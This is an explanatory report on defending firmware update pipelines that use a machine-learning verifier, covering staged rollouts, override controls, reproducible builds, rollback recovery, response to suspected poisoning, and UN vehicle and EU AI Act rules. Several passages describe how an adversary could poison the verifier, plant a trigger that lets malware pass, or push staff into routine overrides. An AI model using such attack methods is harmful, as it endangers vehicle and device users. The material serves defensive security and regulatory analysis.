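An adversary can defeat a staged rollout with a delayed payload, malicious code that does nothing until the release is complete. If the code activates on day 20, it is already on all one million devices, and the first stage will have looked like a success. Longer stages help only if they outlast the delay, which the adversary chooses. The hidden code in the DAEMON Tools installers waited for commands, and nobody found it for about a month. The maker can run some test devices with their clocks set forward, which may expose code that waits for a date but won't expose code that waits for a command.

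A small first stage can also miss an attack on a few chosen victims. The DAEMON Tools attackers sent their remote-control program to only about a dozen machines. If an adversary planned to harm 12 particular devices out of a million, a random 1% would include at least one of them only 11% of the time.

The adversary must also be unable to change the rollout stages. In the attack on cPGuard, about 2,950 servers installed a fake update in roughly 70 minutes. A daily limit on installations would have reduced that number only if the intruder, who had the key to the update storage, couldn't also raise the limit.

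For brake firmware, even 10,000 exposed cars is a serious outcome. The maker can add an earlier stage on test benches and its own vehicles, and include every hardware variant in each stage.

Staging also delays legitimate updates. A two-week delay probably matters little for routine updates, given that firmware was 19.2 months old on average in a survey of 1.06 million internet-reachable devices cited by Tacchella and colleagues. The delay matters more for an urgent safety fix.

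### When the blocked update is a safety fix

Rejecting an update can cause harm because the devices keep the fault that the update would have fixed. If a brake fault causes two crashes a week across a fleet and the verifier wrongly blocks the fix for three weeks, the delay leads to about six crashes. The maker should therefore treat false rejection as a hazard in its safety analysis and set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for a person to confirm or overrule the rejection of an urgent fix.

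An override lets authorised staff release an update that the verifier has rejected, but an adversary could also use it to bypass the verifier. An intruder in the build system could hide malicious code in a real safety fix, and the urgency that justifies the override would leave reviewers less time to find the code.

The adversary could also make overrides routine by poisoning the verifier to reject legitimate updates. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, a maker with 20 updates a year needs an override about once every 20 months. If poisoning raised the rate to 50%, staff would need about ten overrides a year and might start approving them without much thought. A malicious update could then get through even if the verifier rejected it.

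MITRE's *Secure Firmware Update* recommends that only authenticated and authorised administrators be able to start an update manually. Overrides need at least the same restriction, and a maker could add others:

- Two people from different teams approve the override, and neither of them wrote the fix.
- The approval covers one file, which they identify by its hash, and expires after a few days.
- The update contains only the fix, so that reviewers have less code to read.
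- The signature check, the tests and the first release stage still apply, though the stage may last hours instead of a week.
- Someone else reviews every override afterwards and tracks how often staff use it, because a sudden rise may be a sign of poisoning.

Overrides are harder to manage if the verifier runs in each vehicle, because the maker has to send them to every vehicle and anyone who can forge one can switch off the check. The maker should limit each override to a single file hash and sign it with a different key from the one that signs updates. A maker that runs the verifier itself, before signing an update, doesn't have to send overrides to vehicles.

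### Checks that fail for different reasons

A second check helps most if the adversary can't defeat it with the same poisoned data. Reproducible builds are a good example because they involve no training data. In a reproducible build, the same source code, compiler and settings always produce an identical file. Two teams compile the update on separate systems and compare the hashes of the unsigned files. If an intruder has tampered with one system, the hashes differ and the maker can stop the release.

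Building the software on two separate systems and comparing the resulting files could have exposed the attack on DAEMON Tools, if the source code and the second system were clean. This check can't detect malicious source code, because both teams would compile the same malicious program and get matching files. The maker also can't rebuild a component that a supplier delivers only as a binary, so the supplier would have to do its own double build.

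The formal proofs that Tacchella and colleagues propose also use no training data. Some concern a program's control flow graph, a map of the order in which its parts can run. The strict version requires the update's graph to have the same structure as a trusted reference, which suits updates that change only settings or data. The looser version allows new paths as long as the old ones stay intact. Most updates with new functions would need it, but it might also permit a new path to malicious code. The team tested its prototype on applications from OP-TEE, a small operating system for the protected area of a processor.

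If a second model trained on different data must also accept each update, an adversary has to poison both models. If the chance of poisoning each training set is 10% and the sets are completely separate, the chance of poisoning both is 1%. If both models learn from the same public malware collection, one set of planted files can poison both, and the chance may stay near 10%. The training sets should therefore have different sources and labellers as well as different files. Requiring both models to accept an update also increases false rejections. If each model wrongly rejects 3% of legitimate updates, a maker that issues 20 updates a year would average up to 1.2 false rejections a year, instead of 0.6 with one model.

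Even an unpoisoned second model may miss a malicious update if the trigger also helps malware evade clean models. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues tested an unpoisoned Windows classifier that accepted 70% of the malware with the trigger, so a second model like it would have added little protection.

### Returning devices to a safe version

Suppose version 14 of some firmware is clean and version 15 turns out to be malicious. Devices with rollback protection will refuse to reinstall version 14. MITRE treats rollback protection as optional and warns that it can complicate a device's processes. A maker that uses it can package the code of version 14 as version 16, sign it and release it as an ordinary update. A poisoned verifier might reject version 16, so the maker may need the override here too. Testing this procedure before an attack can save the maker time.

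Recovery may fail if the malicious firmware controls the update process, because the firmware could block version 16 or falsely report installing it. The recovery function is safer in a bootloader that the firmware can't change. Without such a bootloader, a workshop may have to reprogram each unit by hand.

Restoring clean code also doesn't undo what the malicious code has already done. After removing an update like the fake one for cPGuard, server owners still have to replace stolen credentials and look for backdoors.

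### Responding to suspected poisoning

A maker may suspect poisoning after it finds an intruder in its build system, sees two models disagree about an update, or learns that the verifier accepted a malicious file. The first step is to stop the verifier from approving updates and pause any release that has not yet reached every device. If the verifier can only add rejections, the other checks keep working without it. If it had replaced an engineer's review, the maker has to restore that review before releasing anything else.

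Suspending the verifier should make the pipeline stricter, because an adversary might raise suspicion about the verifier to get it switched off. For example, a second engineer could review every update until the verifier is back in use. The maker should also save the suspect model, its training data and its past scores before anyone changes them, since investigators will need all three.

Next, the maker finds every model trained on the suspect data, which is much faster with signed provenance records, and every update those models accepted. In the earlier example, an intruder was in the build system from March to September. The poisoned verifier has judged updates only since the retraining in June, but the intruder could have tampered with releases since March, so the maker needs to check every release from March to September. At 20 releases a year, that is about ten, few enough for engineers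 to examine each one thoroughly.

A package registry has far too many releases to review by hand. The operator could rescore every accepted release with a model from before the attack and review the ones it rejects first. The older model may miss recent malware, and it will miss malware with a trigger that also evades unpoisoned models, so the releases it accepts are not necessarily safe.

The rejected updates need a second look as well, because one of them may be a safety fix that devices are still waiting for.

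Once the maker has repaired or retrained the verifier, it can run the new model alongside the other checks for a while without letting it decide anything. A maker that ships 20 updates a year would have only five new releases to test in three months, so most of the comparison has to use archived releases whose labels don't depend on the old verifier.

### Rules for vehicle updates

Two United Nations regulations set conditions for approving new vehicle types. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, matches each with an industry standard on its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity and corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434, on security engineering over a vehicle's life. Regulation 156 covers software updates, and the closest standard is ISO 24089, on the engineering of updates and the campaigns that deliver them.

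An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider. One is software manipulated before the update process, even though the process itself is intact. This description fits malicious code that enters before signing. Another is an attack on the update server that blocks the release of critical updates, which has the same effect as a poisoned verifier that blocks a safety fix.

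The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and the conditions for running it. The documentation must also confirm that the update will run safely and securely and that it has passed verification and validation. A learned verifier could contribute to that last confirmation, but these requirements don't mention classifiers or training data.

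If an over-the-air update would be unsafe to install while driving, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation. The user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded.

Commercial guides differ slightly on the rule for failed updates. UL Solutions, a certification company, says the previous state must be restorable if an update fails or stops partway. The software company itemis says a failed update must not leave the vehicle inoperable. Both versions mainly protect against interrupted installations. A malicious update that installs correctly hasn't failed in this sense, so a maker that can recover from a failed installation still needs a way to replace version 15 in the example.

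Regulation 156 is also changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2025/142* (2025) records a proposal that certificates state which series of amendments they cover, because manufacturers may have to change their update management systems to meet the new series.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act addresses data poisoning directly only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. They may use backup and fail-safe plans to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning while in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A verifier that learns from the updates it has accepted creates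 this kind of feedback loop.

Article 15 sets no maximum poison rate and prescribes no test for backdoors. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but accuracy on clean data does not show a buyer whether the system has a backdoor. *NIST AI 100-2* (2025), from the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks and the known defences against them in more technical detail, but it is a voluntary reference and sets no pass mark either.

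*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

### Whether an update verifier is high-risk

An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

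A verifier for brake or infusion-pump firmware could well meet the second test. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that cybersecurity components can count as safety components if their failure could endanger people or property. The danger has to be more than theoretical. The draft counts both false negatives and false positives as failures, so letting through a malicious update or blocking a safety fix could qualify. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the amendment, but the amendment kept the test based on the consequences of failure.

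Where the verifier runs may also affect how it is classified. A verifier inside a pump or a vehicle gateway is clearly part of the product, but one that runs on the maker's server before signing is harder to classify. Under the draft, a safety component is part of a product or intended to be, but a remote service can also be high-risk if it meets all the conditions.

The duties depend on the type of product. Annex I of the *EU AI Act* divides the product laws into two sections, and Article 15 applies directly only to products in Section A, such as medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars. Instead, Article 109 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain later rules for vehicles. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to add matching requirements to the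 Machinery Regulation.

Annex III of the EU AI Act has a category for critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as covering digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside this category but may still be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

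The table shows how these rules apply to update verifiers when a product needs a third-party assessment and a wrong verdict could endanger people.

| Where the verifier's updates go | Likely position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| Medical devices | High-risk, with Article 15 in force from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | High-risk, with requirements due in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |
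| Cars | High-risk, but duties depend on later vehicle rules |
| Power, water or traffic systems | Not high-risk through Annex III if the verifier is solely for cybersecurity |

If a high-risk system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements, the amendment treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers them.

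Older verifiers may be exempt from the Act's duties for some time. The Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a maker could keep retraining an old verifier on new data for years without having to meet the Act's requirements on data poisoning.
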